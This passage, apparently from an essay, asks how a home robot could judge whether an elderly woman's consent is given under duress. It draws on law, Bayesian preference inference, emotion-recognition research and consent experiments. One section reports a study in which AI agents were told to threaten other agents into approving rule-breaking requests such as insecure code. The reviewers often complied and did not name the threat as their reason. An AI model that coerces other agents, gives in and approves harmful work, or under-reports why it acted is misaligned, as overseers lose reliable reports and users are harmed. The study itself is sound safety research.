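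A robot's designer could borrow this structure but should change several details. A court requires proof because it may send someone to prison. The robot can withdraw its conclusion on much weaker evidence, because a mistake usually means that Ada's nephew waits for the card. The robot's list should also be longer. A threat to beat Ada next week may not put her in fear of immediate violence, and a threat to report her driving certainly doesn't, yet both can be duress.

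Section 75 applies only to circumstances that the defendant knew about, but a robot could not rely on ignorance alone, because the Act also asks whether any belief in consent was reasonable, given all the circumstances and any steps the defendant took to check. If a robot ignored shouting in the hallway, its belief in consent would be hard to defend as reasonable.

The largest change is in what can rebut the presumption. A defendant in court can give evidence that the complainant agreed freely, but in Ada's case the nephew's assurance counts for nothing. Another yes from Ada counts for little more, because the threat that produced her first answer would also produce the second.

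### A rule set for Ada

With these changes, the rules for Ada's card might be:

1. If Ada says yes to a particular act and understands what it involves, conclude for now that she validly consents to it.
2. If someone has deceived her about what the act is, or has moved her body to produce the sign of agreement, conclude that she has not consented. No argument or assurance can reverse this. The robot has to ask her again about the real act.
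3. If anyone has put her under duress to get her agreement, by threatening her or someone else, withdraw the conclusion that she validly consents.
4. Restore that conclusion only on evidence that the threat could not have produced.
5. Apply rule 3 to what the threatener demands, and not to what Ada asks for to protect herself.
6. Treat a withdrawn conclusion as a lack of permission, not as proof that Ada objects.

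Suppose the nephew says, "Tell it yes or I'll break your wrist," and Ada tells the robot to give him the card. Under rule 1 the robot infers that she consents, but under rule 3 it withdraws that inference. The nephew laughs and says he was joking, and Ada agrees. Rule 4 prevents the robot from relying on either remark, since she would also have reason to agree if he had meant the threat. After he leaves, Ada asks the robot to pay a locksmith, and rule 5 lets it do so.

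Rule 6 matters because the robot may have a reason other than consent to hand over the card, such as keeping Ada from being hurt. The rule only prevents the robot from recording the handover as something she permitted. It doesn't determine whether the robot should hand over the card under duress.

The rules have two serious weaknesses. First, they don't define when a threat ends. If the nephew once broke Ada's wrist and visits every week, she may never be wholly free of the threat. A robot that applied rule 4 rigidly would then never let her lend him anything again, which would protect her money but take away her control over it.

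The other weakness is that rule 3 requires the robot to know about the threat. If the nephew threatened Ada in the hallway and the robot didn't hear, only rule 1 applies, and the robot treats her yes as though it had ruled duress out. It needs a way to represent the possibility of a threat it hasn't observed.

### Learning from choices

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to choose actions that earn it reward. An inverse reinforcement learning program instead observes someone's actions and infers what that person was trying to achieve. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published some of the first algorithms for this in 2000. Early methods looked for a set of goals that would make the observed behaviour better than the alternatives.

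But people make mistakes, so later methods usually assume that they choose better options more often, though not always. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use the standard formula, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to

exp(β × the value of the option)

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The robot calculates the probability of an option by dividing the figure for that option by the total for all the options the person could have chosen. The number β describes how reliably the person picks what is better for them. When β is zero they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best option.

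The robot then applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the observed choice if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

The two hypotheses are that Ada is willing and that she is unwilling. "Willing" here means that she would want her nephew to have the card even if nobody threatened her, so a robbery victim who hands over her wallet would not count as willing. To illustrate the inference with invented numbers, suppose that handing over the card is worth +10 to a willing Ada and −10 to an unwilling one, that refusing is worth 0 to both, and that β is 0.2. The robot starts with a probability of one half that she is willing.

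If Ada is willing, the figure for handing over the card is exp(0.2 × 10) = exp(2), or about 7.39. The figure for refusing is exp(0) = 1. She therefore hands it over with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 1) = 0.88. If she is unwilling, the figure for handing it over is exp(−2), or about 0.135, so she hands it over with probability 0.135 / (0.135 + 1) = 0.12.

Ada hands over the card. Both hypotheses started at a probability of one half, so the probability that she is willing is now 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88. A robot that never considers threats would stop there, fairly confident that she wants her nephew to have the card.

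Now suppose the robot knows that he will hurt her if she refuses, so that refusing is worth −30. The figure for refusing falls to exp(−6), or about 0.0025. A willing Ada hands over the card with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 0.0025) = 0.9997, and an unwilling Ada does so with probability 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.0025) = 0.982. Both would almost certainly comply, so her compliance barely distinguishes them, which is an example of Pollock's undercutting. The probability that she is willing is 0.9997 / (0.9997 + 0.982), or about 0.50, where it started.

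The effect depends on the size of the threat. If the nephew's threat made refusing worth only −5, an unwilling Ada would hand over the card 27% of the time, and her yes would still raise the probability that she is willing to 0.78. A refusal becomes more informative under a serious threat. With no threat, a refusal would leave a 12% chance that Ada was willing. If refusing is worth −30 and she still refuses, the chance is about 2%, because she would be unlikely to accept a beating to keep a card she wanted to give away.

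#### When the robot does not know about the threat

Usually the robot can't tell whether there is a threat. Suppose it gives a threat a prior probability of 10%, whether or not Ada is willing. There are then four possible situations: Ada is willing or unwilling, with or without a threat. For each situation, the robot multiplies the prior probability by the chance that Ada would hand over the card, then divides the result by the sum of all four products.

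| Situation | Prior | Chance she hands it over | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing, no threat | 0.45 | 0.881 | 0.396 | 0.72 |
| Unwilling, no threat | 0.45 | 0.119 | 0.054 | 0.10 |
| Willing, threat | 0.05 | 1.000 | 0.050 | 0.09 |
| Unwilling, threat | 0.05 | 0.982 | 0.049 | 0.09 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.549 | 1.00 |

The designer must still decide which of these probabilities the robot should use. The chance that Ada is willing is 0.81, the sum of the two willing rows. But in one of those rows her nephew has threatened her, and a man who threatens someone can't claim her permission by arguing that she might have agreed anyway. The figure that best matches valid consent is therefore 0.72, the chance that she is both willing and unthreatened. The designer has to supply the rule that duress defeats consent, because it can't be derived from the statistics.

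Her yes also raises the probability that she was threatened from 10% to 18%, because threatened people nearly always say yes, while unthreatened people in this example do so only half the time.

The result depends heavily on the prior. If the robot put the chance of a threat at 0.5 because of what it knew about the nephew, the chance that Ada was willing and unthreatened would be only 0.30 after the same yes. The robot has to get the prior and the other evidence from what it knows about the household and what it can observe.

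#### When coercers choose their victims

So far the calculation has assumed that a willing Ada is as likely to face a threat as an unwilling one. That is unrealistic, because a nephew who expects her to agree has little reason to threaten her. Suppose instead that he threatens her in 18% of cases where she is unwilling and 2% of cases where she is willing. He still threatens her in 10% of cases overall.

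The products for the four situations, in the order of the table, become 0.432, 0.049, 0.010 and 0.088, which add up to 0.579. The chance that Ada is willing and unthreatened is 0.432 / 0.579, or about 0.75. It has risen slightly from 0.72, because a willing Ada now rarely faces a threat.

But discovering a threat now has a much larger effect. If Ada is under threat and hands over the card, the probability that she is willing is only 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.088), or about 10%, instead of 50%. The threat is evidence that she is unwilling, because her nephew knows her and evidently thought that asking would not be enough. In Pollock's terms, the threat now rebuts the conclusion that she is willing, as well as undercutting the inference from her handing over the card.

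The small rise to 0.75 also depends on keeping the overall rate of threats at 10%. If the nephew threatened Ada in half the cases when she was unwilling, and still in 2% of the others, the chance that she was willing and unthreatened would fall to 0.60. A designer therefore has to estimate both how often people make threats and whom they threaten. Some coercers also threaten people who would have agreed, out of habit or a wish for control, so a threat does not prove that the victim is unwilling.

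### The option the robot wrongly thinks she has

A robot that leaves threats out of its model wrongly assumes that Ada could have refused safely. Freedman and colleagues study the general case, in which a robot is wrong about the options a person was choosing from. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one he notices. A robot that assumes he also saw the cheaper, larger packet concludes that he likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

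They classify such mistakes by comparing the options the robot thinks a person had with the options the person really had. They simulated people demonstrating routes across small grids containing lava, with 24 trials for each type of mistake, and measured the damage by comparing how well the robot did after learning with the wrong options and with the right ones.

The median loss was zero for every type, so the mistake often made no difference to what the robot did. The large losses came when the options the robot thought the person had only partly overlapped with the real ones, and the best option of all was one the person didn't have. Freedman and colleagues report that these losses could be ten times as large as the worst losses from the most closely related mistakes. In the extreme case, the robot infers from the person's choice that they want the opposite of what they really want.

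An unseen threat fits that description. If Ada is unwilling, she can either hand over the card or refuse and be hurt, but the robot thinks she can hand it over or refuse safely. Handing it over is the only option in both sets, and her best option, refusing safely, is only in the robot's. When she hands over the card, the robot sees her choose the worst option in its set for an unwilling person, and concludes that she must be willing. The experiments show that this type of mistake is particularly harmful, but they used simulated people and simple grids, so they don't show how often it would happen in a home.

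It is also hard to notice. Freedman and colleagues point out that if a person does something the robot thought impossible, the robot can tell that its model is wrong and fall back on a safe behaviour. Ada handing over the card would never trigger this check, because the robot had already allowed for that possibility.

Assuming that Ada is more rational makes the mistake worse. If β were 1 instead of 0.2, a robot that ignored threats would put the chance that she was willing above 0.9999, while a robot that knew about the threat would still put it at 0.50. The designer should therefore always give threats a nonzero probability, however trustworthy the household seems. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, so a robot that starts out certain that nobody threatens Ada would remain certain even after hearing her nephew threaten her.

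### What behaviour alone cannot show

Even with threats added, the model still depends on an assumption about how Ada chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that observation can't supply that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes her habits, errors and biases. The robot sees only the actions. For any pattern of behaviour and any set of wants, some planner connects the two, because a planner could ignore the wants and produce the same actions regardless.

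Ada's numbers illustrate the difficulty. Each of these descriptions implies that she hands over the card 88% of the time:

- She wants her nephew to have it (+10) and usually picks what she prefers.
- She wants to keep it (−10) but usually picks what she likes less, so that β is −0.2.
- She wants to keep it (−10) and usually picks what she prefers, but a threat makes refusing worth −20.

More observation can help the robot tell whether Ada is acting under threat, for example if it sees what she does when her nephew can't reach her. But the robot could never rule out that she picks what she likes less, because reversing the sign of β and of every value leaves all the probabilities in every situation the same.

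Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor, doesn't solve this problem. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The program for the reversed Ada is only a few symbols longer than the program for the ordinary one, so the two explanations are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations, such as that Ada wants nothing and just behaves as she does, are about as short as any explanation can be. They argue that a reasonable explanation is longer because it has to include the details of human bias.

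As a result, a robot that picks one explanation and acts on it could do great harm. In their setting, the robot can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

#### What this implies for duress

The result assumes that the robot knows everything about Ada's surroundings and how she behaves in every situation, including when somebody coerces her. The robot can therefore detect a threat, but it has difficulty interpreting how she responds. Suppose Ada keeps the card when she is alone and gives it up when her nephew threatens her. Anyone would say that she is afraid, but she would behave in the same way if she enjoyed giving things to people who threatened her.

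In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a related case in which a robot overrides a person's behaviour, by means ranging from manipulative advertising to coercive brain surgery. Either her wants changed when the robot intervened, or they stayed the same and her behaviour stopped serving them. Both interpretations predict every action correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann think the one on which her wants conveniently changed should have a very low probability, but the robot has to start with that judgement.

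They propose to measure overriding by how badly the person ends up, judged by her original wants. On that measure, the nephew's threat leaves an unwilling Ada 10 points worse off, because she could otherwise have refused and scored 0. But they concede that the measure has no natural zero. Without one, someone who merely failed to make Ada perfectly rational would also count as overriding her. The measure needs a baseline of what others owe her, just as the distinction between threats and offers did.

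It can also help to know how someone reached a decision. In another appendix, a poker player called Alice calls a bet with a very strong hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and have judged from his confident manner that he has a better hand. She calls either way, but her reasoning would show which she wants. A robot can't observe Ada's reasoning directly. It can ask her to explain, but if she is under threat, she may be no more free to answer honestly than she was to refuse.

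#### Replies

Critics have replied that the same reasoning would rule out simplicity as a guide in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists also divide what they observe into two parts, the laws of nature and the starting conditions, and someone could invent absurd divisions there too, such as a law that lists everything that ever happens. The critics also point out that Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are short, but argue only informally that the reasonable one is longer. Human behaviour is complicated, so a complicated account of wants and biases might be the shortest way to generate it.

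This is a fair criticism of the claim about absurd explanations, and the paper calls those arguments mostly qualitative. It is less effective against the reversed Ada, who is nearly as simple as the real one. A strict preference for the shorter program might reject her by a few symbols, but the choice of programming language can determine that margin, so it is a poor basis for decisions about Ada's savings.

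The comparison with physics also leaves out the robot's need to tell which of Ada's actions express what she wants. To do that, the robot has to separate her wants from the way she plans, which it doesn't have to do just to predict whether she will hand over the card, with or without a threat.

In practice, people read one another fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, which the two researchers call normative assumptions. They say a promising method is to start with the noisy-choice formula and then adjust it to fit a person's systematic errors. The formula already contains one normative assumption, because a positive β excludes the reversed Ada before the robot has observed anything.

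The robot needs at least two more assumptions to recognise duress: that people want to avoid being hurt, and that a threat does not suddenly make them want what the threatener demands. Both are reasonable, and a designer should state them openly. The second covers only sudden changes, so it doesn't help with preferences that pressure has shaped over many years.

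## How to look for evidence of duress

Ada's robot did not hear her nephew threaten her in the hallway. When he asks for the card and she agrees, the robot has to judge from what it sees and hears in the room and what it already knows about them. A sign helps only if it occurs more often under duress than without it. Suppose her nephew answers for her in 60% of the cases where he has threatened her and in 20% of the others. Hearing him answer for her would then triple the odds that he has threatened her. If he did it equally often in both cases, the robot could not use it as evidence of a threat, however rude it was.

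Designers will rarely have such percentages, because people who give in to a threat often tell nobody. But they can compare the signs roughly.

| What the robot observes | Why it may point to duress | Ordinary explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else is in the room or on the phone | A threat works best when the person who made it can check the answer | Relatives usually ask for things while they are visiting |
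| Someone answers for Ada or won't leave her side | He may want to stop her from saying something else | She is tired or hard of hearing, and he is helping |
| The request departs from her habits | It may serve someone else's plans | A birthday, an illness, a broken boiler |
| Someone else gains from the act | People who make threats usually want something | People who receive gifts gain too |
| Her wording is unusual | She may be repeating what he told her to say | She is reading from a note |
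| Her voice shakes or drops to a whisper | She may be afraid | A cold, age, a sleeping guest |
| Her face is tense or blank | She may be afraid | Pain, concentration, boredom |
| Her pulse rises or she sweats | She may be afraid | Stairs, coffee, a fever |

The facts about the situation are generally better evidence than Ada's voice, face or pulse, because they are harder to disguise. Her nephew can tell her to smile, but he can't take her money without someone gaining from it. Each fact proves little alone, since he is present and stands to gain nearly every time he asks for anything, including when he asks innocently. The robot learns more from a combination, such as a request for £2,000 late at night from Ada, who normally takes out £40 on Fridays, while her nephew answers the robot's questions.

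Banks already look for similar combinations of signs. In 2011 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network advised them to watch for withdrawals that don't fit an older customer's history, and for a companion who won't let the customer speak or is reluctant to leave the customer's side. It warned them not to treat any single sign as proof.

Some of these signs are unreliable in the worst households. If Ada's nephew has forced her to lend him the card every Friday for a year, the next Friday's loan fits her habits. His absence isn't very reassuring either, since he could have threatened her last week or be waiting in the car.

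The best evidence is the threat itself. If the robot hears him say "You remember what happened last time," it learns more than it could from hours of watching her face. Ada may also reveal the pressure when she explains her answer, for instance by saying "He says I have to."

### Stress, calm and the reading of emotion

A racing pulse shows that Ada's body is roused, but not why. People get nervous even about things they want, such as an operation or the sale of a house. A robot that treated stress as duress would interfere most often with her biggest decisions, because people worry about those.

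Appearing calm is poor evidence that a person is acting freely. Some victims calmly decide to give in, and someone who has lived with a violent relative may have learned to hide fear because showing it makes the relative angrier. Software could also easily mistake tonic immobility for calm.

Software has done badly at detecting lies from stress in a speaker's voice. Some American police forces bought programs that were supposed to do this. In a field test published in 2008, Kelly Damphousse and colleagues asked more than 300 people in an Oklahoma jail about recent drug use and compared their answers with urine tests. The programs detected about 15% of the people who lied. Detecting duress from vocal stress is a different task, but it would require a similar inference from a sound in the voice to its cause.

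Psychologists disagree about how much faces reveal about emotions. Paul Ekman and others argued from the 1960s onwards that a few basic emotions, including fear and anger, have characteristic expressions that people everywhere recognise. In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and four co-authors, who had begun with different views, reviewed the evidence and found that people scowl when angry, or smile when happy, more often than chance would predict. But people often express the same emotion in other ways or make the same face for other reasons, and expressions vary between cultures and situations.

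Western textbooks illustrate fear with wide eyes and a gasping mouth. When Carlos Crivelli and colleagues showed this face to adolescents in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, they tended to pick it as the angry or threatening one. A robot that learned to read expressions from a different population might therefore mistake a victim's fear for aggression.

Other researchers think that the sceptics go too far. In 2021, Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues used a program to classify expressions in six million videos from 144 countries, and found that particular expressions tend to accompany similar occasions around the world. This is good evidence that facial expressions vary systematically with the situation. It doesn't show what the people in the videos felt, much less that a program could detect whether someone had threatened them. Even a perfect fear detector could not distinguish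 Ada's fear of her nephew from her fear that he will crash the car.

The European Union's AI Act reflects these doubts. Its preamble lists limited reliability, specificity and generalisability among the reasons for concern about emotion recognition, the same three shortcomings that Barrett's review identified. The Act bans systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and classes most other emotion recognition systems as high-risk.

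A private home is not normally a workplace, so the ban would probably not stop a robot from reading Ada's face, though it might stop the robot from reading the face of her paid home help. The Act's definition covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat. Noticing that somebody has raised their voice doesn't count unless the system uses it to infer an emotion, and analysing the words of a transcript doesn't count at all. A designer who concentrates on what people say, who is present and who benefits will therefore face fewer legal restrictions and have better evidence.

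### How well people judge pressure from outside

People badly misjudge how much pressure someone else is under, even when they can picture the situation exactly, so a designer may not do better by copying human observers.

In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019), Sommers and Bohns investigated whether judges can tell how free people feel to refuse a police search. They recruited 203 students at an American university and randomly divided them into two groups. An experimenter, also a student and in ordinary clothes, asked each person in one group to unlock their phone and hand it over. The experimenter said only that they needed to take it out of the room for a moment "to check for some things". People in the other group sat in the same laboratory, met the same experimenters and read a description of the request, then predicted what they would do and what a reasonable person would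 do.

Of the 103 people the experimenters actually asked, 100 handed over their phones. Only 28% of the people who imagined the request said they would have done so, and 14% said a reasonable person would. The people who had faced the request also reported feeling less free to refuse, averaging 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, while the predictions of those who imagined it averaged 4.1.

An observer would have seen little sign of this. According to the experimenters' notes, 56 people handed over their phones without hesitating and another 15 paused but said nothing. Many of those who asked a question only wanted to clarify the instructions, for example whether to remove the passcode. Only two people voiced unease or objected.

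In a second experiment, Sommers and Bohns told some of the students that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their payment. Afterwards, 81% of these students said they could have refused without penalty. But among the students whom the experimenters actually asked for their phones, 83% of those who had been told this handed them over, compared with 90% of those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling Ada that the card is hers may therefore correct a mistaken belief without making it much easier for her to refuse her nephew in person.

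Sommers and Bohns suggest that people may have complied because they were obeying authority, following a familiar script without thinking, or trying not to insult the experimenter by seeming distrustful. Other experiments found that people refuse more readily when a request comes by email or on a flyer than when someone asks in person. The awkwardness of refusing someone in person is hard to feel when only reading about it.

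#### Replications and limits

The same researchers have repeated the result under other conditions. In *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024), an experimenter asked to read the search history on people's phones. This time 92% agreed, compared with a prediction of 27%. The gap was similar when the researchers asked to search people's bags, and when they used a more representative sample and paid for accurate predictions.

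Going through a search helps people estimate how many others would comply, but they still guess too low. Greco (2024), in *Citizens found to often act against self-interest in granting police consent*, reports an experiment in which people who had only imagined the search guessed 44% on average, and those who had just faced it guessed 67%. The true figure was 95%.

The effect also seems to occur outside laboratories. Over six months in 2006, the Los Angeles police asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search their cars, and all but three agreed. When Sommers and Bohns offered 99 people online a dollar for guessing almost exactly what percentage had agreed, the average guess was about 65%.

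The experiments have limits, several of which the researchers acknowledge. Most participants in the 2019 study were young women at a university they probably trusted, and an experimenter who borrows a phone for five seconds poses less danger than a police officer looking for evidence. But the experimenters had no badge or gun, so compliance with real police could be higher.

Critics can also fairly object that a high rate of agreement does not show that the agreement was involuntary, since nearly everyone passes the salt when a neighbour asks. The difference in how free the two groups felt was less than one point on the scale, much smaller than the gap between predicted and actual agreement. Nobody in the laboratory threatened the students, so they were not under duress in the sense used for Ada.

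For a robot, the experiments still support the conclusions that observers can't be relied on to notice pressure and that a face-to-face yes can be weak evidence of willingness even without a threat. The statistical model of Ada's choices assumed a 12% chance that she would hand over a card she wanted to keep if nobody threatened her. That figure may be far too low when a relative makes an awkward request in her living room.

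### What a system learns from human labels

Suppose a company wants to train a duress detector, so it shows annotators thousands of clips of people agreeing to things and asks whether each person was free to refuse. Like the students who only imagined being asked for their phones, the annotators will probably overestimate how free people were to refuse, and the detector will learn to make the same mistake.

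Collecting more labels would not solve this, because averaging removes errors only when they go in different directions. Paying people for accuracy did not close the gap either. The choice of labellers matters. In the second phone experiment, among students who had heard nothing about a right to refuse, 83% of those who had faced the request thought a reasonable person would comply, compared with 27% of those who had imagined it. A company could learn more by asking the people in the clips, later and somewhere safe, though someone still under threat may not answer honestly.

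Language models raise the same concern, since they learn from what people write. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) gave eight models cases from earlier research by Sommers on consent and deception. Participants in that research thought a lie about the terms of a deal would matter more to the victim than a lie about what the deal basically was, yet they also thought the victim of the lie about terms had consented more. Seven of the eight models showed the same pattern.

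The paper treats this as a success, because the models reproduced a lay view that conflicts with legal doctrine. English sexual offences law is closer to the lay view, since it conclusively presumes a lack of consent when someone lies about the nature of the act. Either way, a model that predicts what ordinary people would say about Ada may still be wrong about her. The experiment tested only deception, but a designer should expect that models might also underestimate pressure.

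A robot can depend less on judgements about Ada's state of mind by looking mainly for what the nephew proposed. Slobogin and Weisburd (2024) discuss people who give up basic rights by agreeing to a government proposal. They argue that courts often don't need to ask whether the choice was voluntary, because the option the government offered was itself illegitimate. Similarly, if the robot knows that the nephew has threatened to break Ada's wrist, it doesn't have to estimate how frightened she is. People usually make proposals in words, so the robot should look there first.

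### Finding threats in what people say

Programs can now recognise explicit threats about as consistently as people do, at least in conversations between AI agents. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent, the requester, ask another, the reviewer, to approve something that broke the rules, such as computer code with a security flaw. In some runs, they told the requester to use coercion and gave it tools to penalise the reviewer or put a named person at risk of harm.

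A language model then read each transcript and recorded whether the requester had expressed a threat. It was told to count any statement, explicit or implied, that refusing would harm the reviewer or someone else, but not mere urgency about a deadline.

To check this scorer, Smith and colleagues recruited 247 people online, who rated 300 transcripts. The raters agreed with the scorer about threats 82% of the time, but they would have agreed about 62% of the time if both had answered at random at the same overall rates. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Here it was 0.53. Two people who rated the same transcript agreed with each other less often, 77% of the time, with a kappa of 0.39.

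So the scorer agreed with people slightly better than they agreed with one another. That is a respectable result, but it leaves no firm standard for judging the scorer. Even with a written definition, people disagreed in nearly a quarter of cases about whether someone had made a threat. Raters and scorer disagreed most on other matters, such as whether the requester had refused an instruction or changed its proposal. Smith and colleagues read 48 of those disagreements and judged that 12 were real mistakes by the scorer. They attributed almost all the others to ambiguous instructions.

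The scorer also missed wordless coercion. Some requesters used a tool to impose a penalty, which the reviewer learned about from a system alert. Similarly, a program that reads only transcripts of conversations in a home would miss a nephew who silently smashes a plate.

The reviewers' explanations would not have helped much either. They approved requests 943 times after a threat. In those approvals, 71 sentences mentioned the threat or its costs, but none gave it as a reason for approving. When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time. They may really have approved because of the requester's other arguments, since threats almost always came with some. But if people behave similarly, Ada is more likely to mention a threat when she refuses than when she gives in, which is when the robot most needs to know about it.

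A threat also doesn't always amount to duress. The scorer counted threats to report the reviewer to senior managers or regulators, but someone with a genuine complaint may be entitled to make such a report. A robot would still have to ask what Ada's nephew owes her and whether his threat has any proper connection to his demand.

Duress will probably be harder to detect in family conversations than in these transcripts. The agents had to put their arguments in writing, whereas relatives can threaten each other by mentioning a shared memory. A robot would also have to transcribe speech first, and could miss an important whispered phrase. The language spoken may matter too. *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) compared how AI systems respond in different languages to coercive control, a pattern of domination within a relationship. A designer should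 not assume that a detector tested only in English will work when Ada and her nephew argue in Polish.

### How many alarms would be true

Because duress is rare, even a detector far better than any described so far would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose duress is behind 1 in every 1,000 requests, and the detector flags 90% of those requests (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 95% of the rest (its specificity).

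Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are made under duress. The detector catches 90 of them. It also raises a false alarm for 5% of the other 99,900 requests, or 4,995 of them. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, about 1.8%, are true.

If Ada made 20 requests a day, the robot would wrongly suspect duress about once a day. She would soon stop paying attention to its questions, as users of AI agents do when they approve one command after another. The detector would also still miss one real case in ten. A request that raises no alarm has only about a 1 in 9,500 chance of being made under duress, mainly because duress was unlikely to begin with.

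Better sensitivity would hardly help. Even if a detector caught every case, only 2% of its alarms would be true. For half of them to be true, it would have to raise no alarm on more than 99.9% of innocent requests.

A designer can increase the share of alarms that are true by choosing when to use the detector. A request for a cup of tea doesn't need to be checked. If duress lay behind 1 in 50 requests to give someone else access to Ada's money, about 27% of the alarms for those requests would be true. The average of 1 in 1,000 also hides large differences between homes, since most will have no duress and a few will have it every week. If Ada's nephew had hurt her before and the robot put the rate for his requests at 1 in 20, about 49% of the alarms for them would be true.

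Adding a second detector helps less when the same event can cause false alarms in both. If two equally good detectors made independent mistakes, the chance of duress after both raised an alarm would be about 24%. But a noisy family argument about football could raise both Ada's pulse and her nephew's voice, setting off both detectors.

The figure of 90% would be hard to establish. Researchers can't threaten people to test a detector, so they would have to use actors or cases that came to light later. Actors may show fear more plainly than real victims, and the cases that come to light may be the obvious ones. Coercers will also adapt. If Ada's nephew learns that the robot listens for threats, he will make them where it can't hear him, such as in the garden. A designer should therefore expect the detector to perform worse in real use than in tests, and should choose a response that does little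 harm if the alarm is false, such as a private question.

### Watching also needs consent

To find evidence of duress, the robot has to watch and listen, and Ada has to consent to that too. Demski relied on warnings on the packaging for that consent, but his robot was only learning how to help around the house. Listening to Ada's family for threats is far more intrusive, and a warning about household help would not cover it.

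The buyer may also be someone other than the user. If Ada's nephew gave her the robot and set it up, he may be the only person who read the warnings. Her visitors haven't agreed to anything. If a relative who wanted to control Ada could make her tell him the password, the record of her conversations, pulse and movements would be very useful to him.

Ada could agree to the monitoring when she is alone and nobody is pressing her, after the robot has explained what it would record and who could see it. She should also be able to change her mind. But if she can turn the monitoring off just by telling the robot to stop, her nephew can force her to do so. The robot could wait a day before obeying, which would give her time to reverse the order once he had gone. But if nobody had threatened her, the robot would be monitoring her without her consent for that day.

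Less intrusive monitoring avoids part of this problem but misses more evidence of duress. The robot could start listening only when someone asks for money or access, analyse the conversation without sending it anywhere, and delete the recording afterwards. Ada might well prefer that. It would protect most of her private life, but the robot would not be listening when her nephew threatened her in the hallway.

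## What to do when duress is possible

Ada has said yes, her nephew is waiting, and the robot did not hear what they said to each other in the hallway. It can hand over the card, refuse, or try to find out more. The choice depends on how likely her consent is to be valid and how bad it would be to wrongly hand over or withhold the card.

### A threshold for acting

Suppose the act brings Ada a benefit b if her consent is valid and does her a harm c if it isn't, while doing nothing brings neither. If p is the probability that her consent is valid, acting is worth p × b − (1 − p) × c on average. This is greater than zero when

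p > c / (b + c)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. If wrongly handing over the card would be nine times as bad for Ada as rightly handing it over would be good, the threshold is 9 / (1 + 9) = 0.9. The earlier calculation put the chance that she was willing and unthreatened at 0.72, so the robot should not hand over the card yet. If unwanted cream in her coffee would do her a quarter as much harm as wanted cream does good, the threshold is 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.2, and the robot can act on much weaker evidence.

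The robot must count only the benefit to Ada. If it also counted the nephew's gain, it would need less evidence of her consent the more he stood to make from her money.

The robot can use the same arithmetic to decide when to ask a question. Suppose a question would settle the matter, and let k be the loss in time and annoyance from asking it. Asking is better than acting straight away if k is less than (1 − p) × c, and better than refusing if k is less than p × b. With b set at 1, handing over the card loses 1.8 on average and refusing gains nothing, while asking gains 0.72 − k. If the robot is 95% sure about the cream, a question is worth asking only if k is less than 0.0125, and almost any question would annoy Ada more than that.

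The formula has a serious gap, because doing nothing is not always harmless. The same calculation gave an 18% chance that Ada's nephew had threatened her. Suppose he would carry out the threat, and a beating would be three times as bad for her as wrongly losing the card. The expected harm from refusing would then be 0.18 × 27, or 4.86, compared with 1.8 for handing it over. So the robot might do better to give him the card to protect her, without treating her yes as permission. But a robot that always reasoned like this would give most to whoever made the worst threats, and her nephew would soon learn to make them. It should therefore look for other options first.

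### Can a wrong be weighed against a benefit?

Many people would object that no amount of convenience can justify wronging someone. If Ada has a right to keep her card, the robot may not give it away just because the expected benefits are large.

The formula can go badly wrong on this point. Suppose an operation would do a patient a hundred times as much good as operating without consent would do harm. The threshold for the probability of consent is then about 0.01, so under the formula, the surgeon could operate on someone who had almost certainly refused. Even the result for cream is odd, because a robot that thought there was only a one in four chance that Ada had agreed to cream would be rude to pour it when it could ask.

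A designer can handle these cases by making the threshold an additional requirement. The robot must first have grounds to conclude that Ada consents, such as a yes or, for trivial things, an established habit. The threshold then determines how strong those grounds must be. With this design, a refusal stops the operation however much good it would do.

But part of the objection remains. If the robot handed over the card in a hundred cases where it was just over 90% sure, it would lack valid consent in nearly ten. It could avoid this by requiring certainty, but then it could never act on what anyone told it.

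Renée Bolinger argues in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* (2019) that consent exists partly to deal with this problem. She imagines Arnold, who asks a surgeon, Beth, for an operation he doesn't strictly need. If the operation were permissible only when he truly and stably wanted it, Beth would risk acting wrongly, because he might be insincere or mistaken about his own wishes. A conscientious surgeon might decline, and Arnold would go without the operation. By consenting, he takes that risk on himself. This works only if Beth can tell that he has consented, so Bolinger holds that communicating consent is normally enough, even if the speaker privately doesn't mean it.

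She sets two conditions. People in the community must know that the behaviour communicates consent and generally be able to avoid that behaviour without undue burden. If you tell your flatmate they can borrow your car and explain where to find the key, you can't complain later that you weren't really thinking about it.

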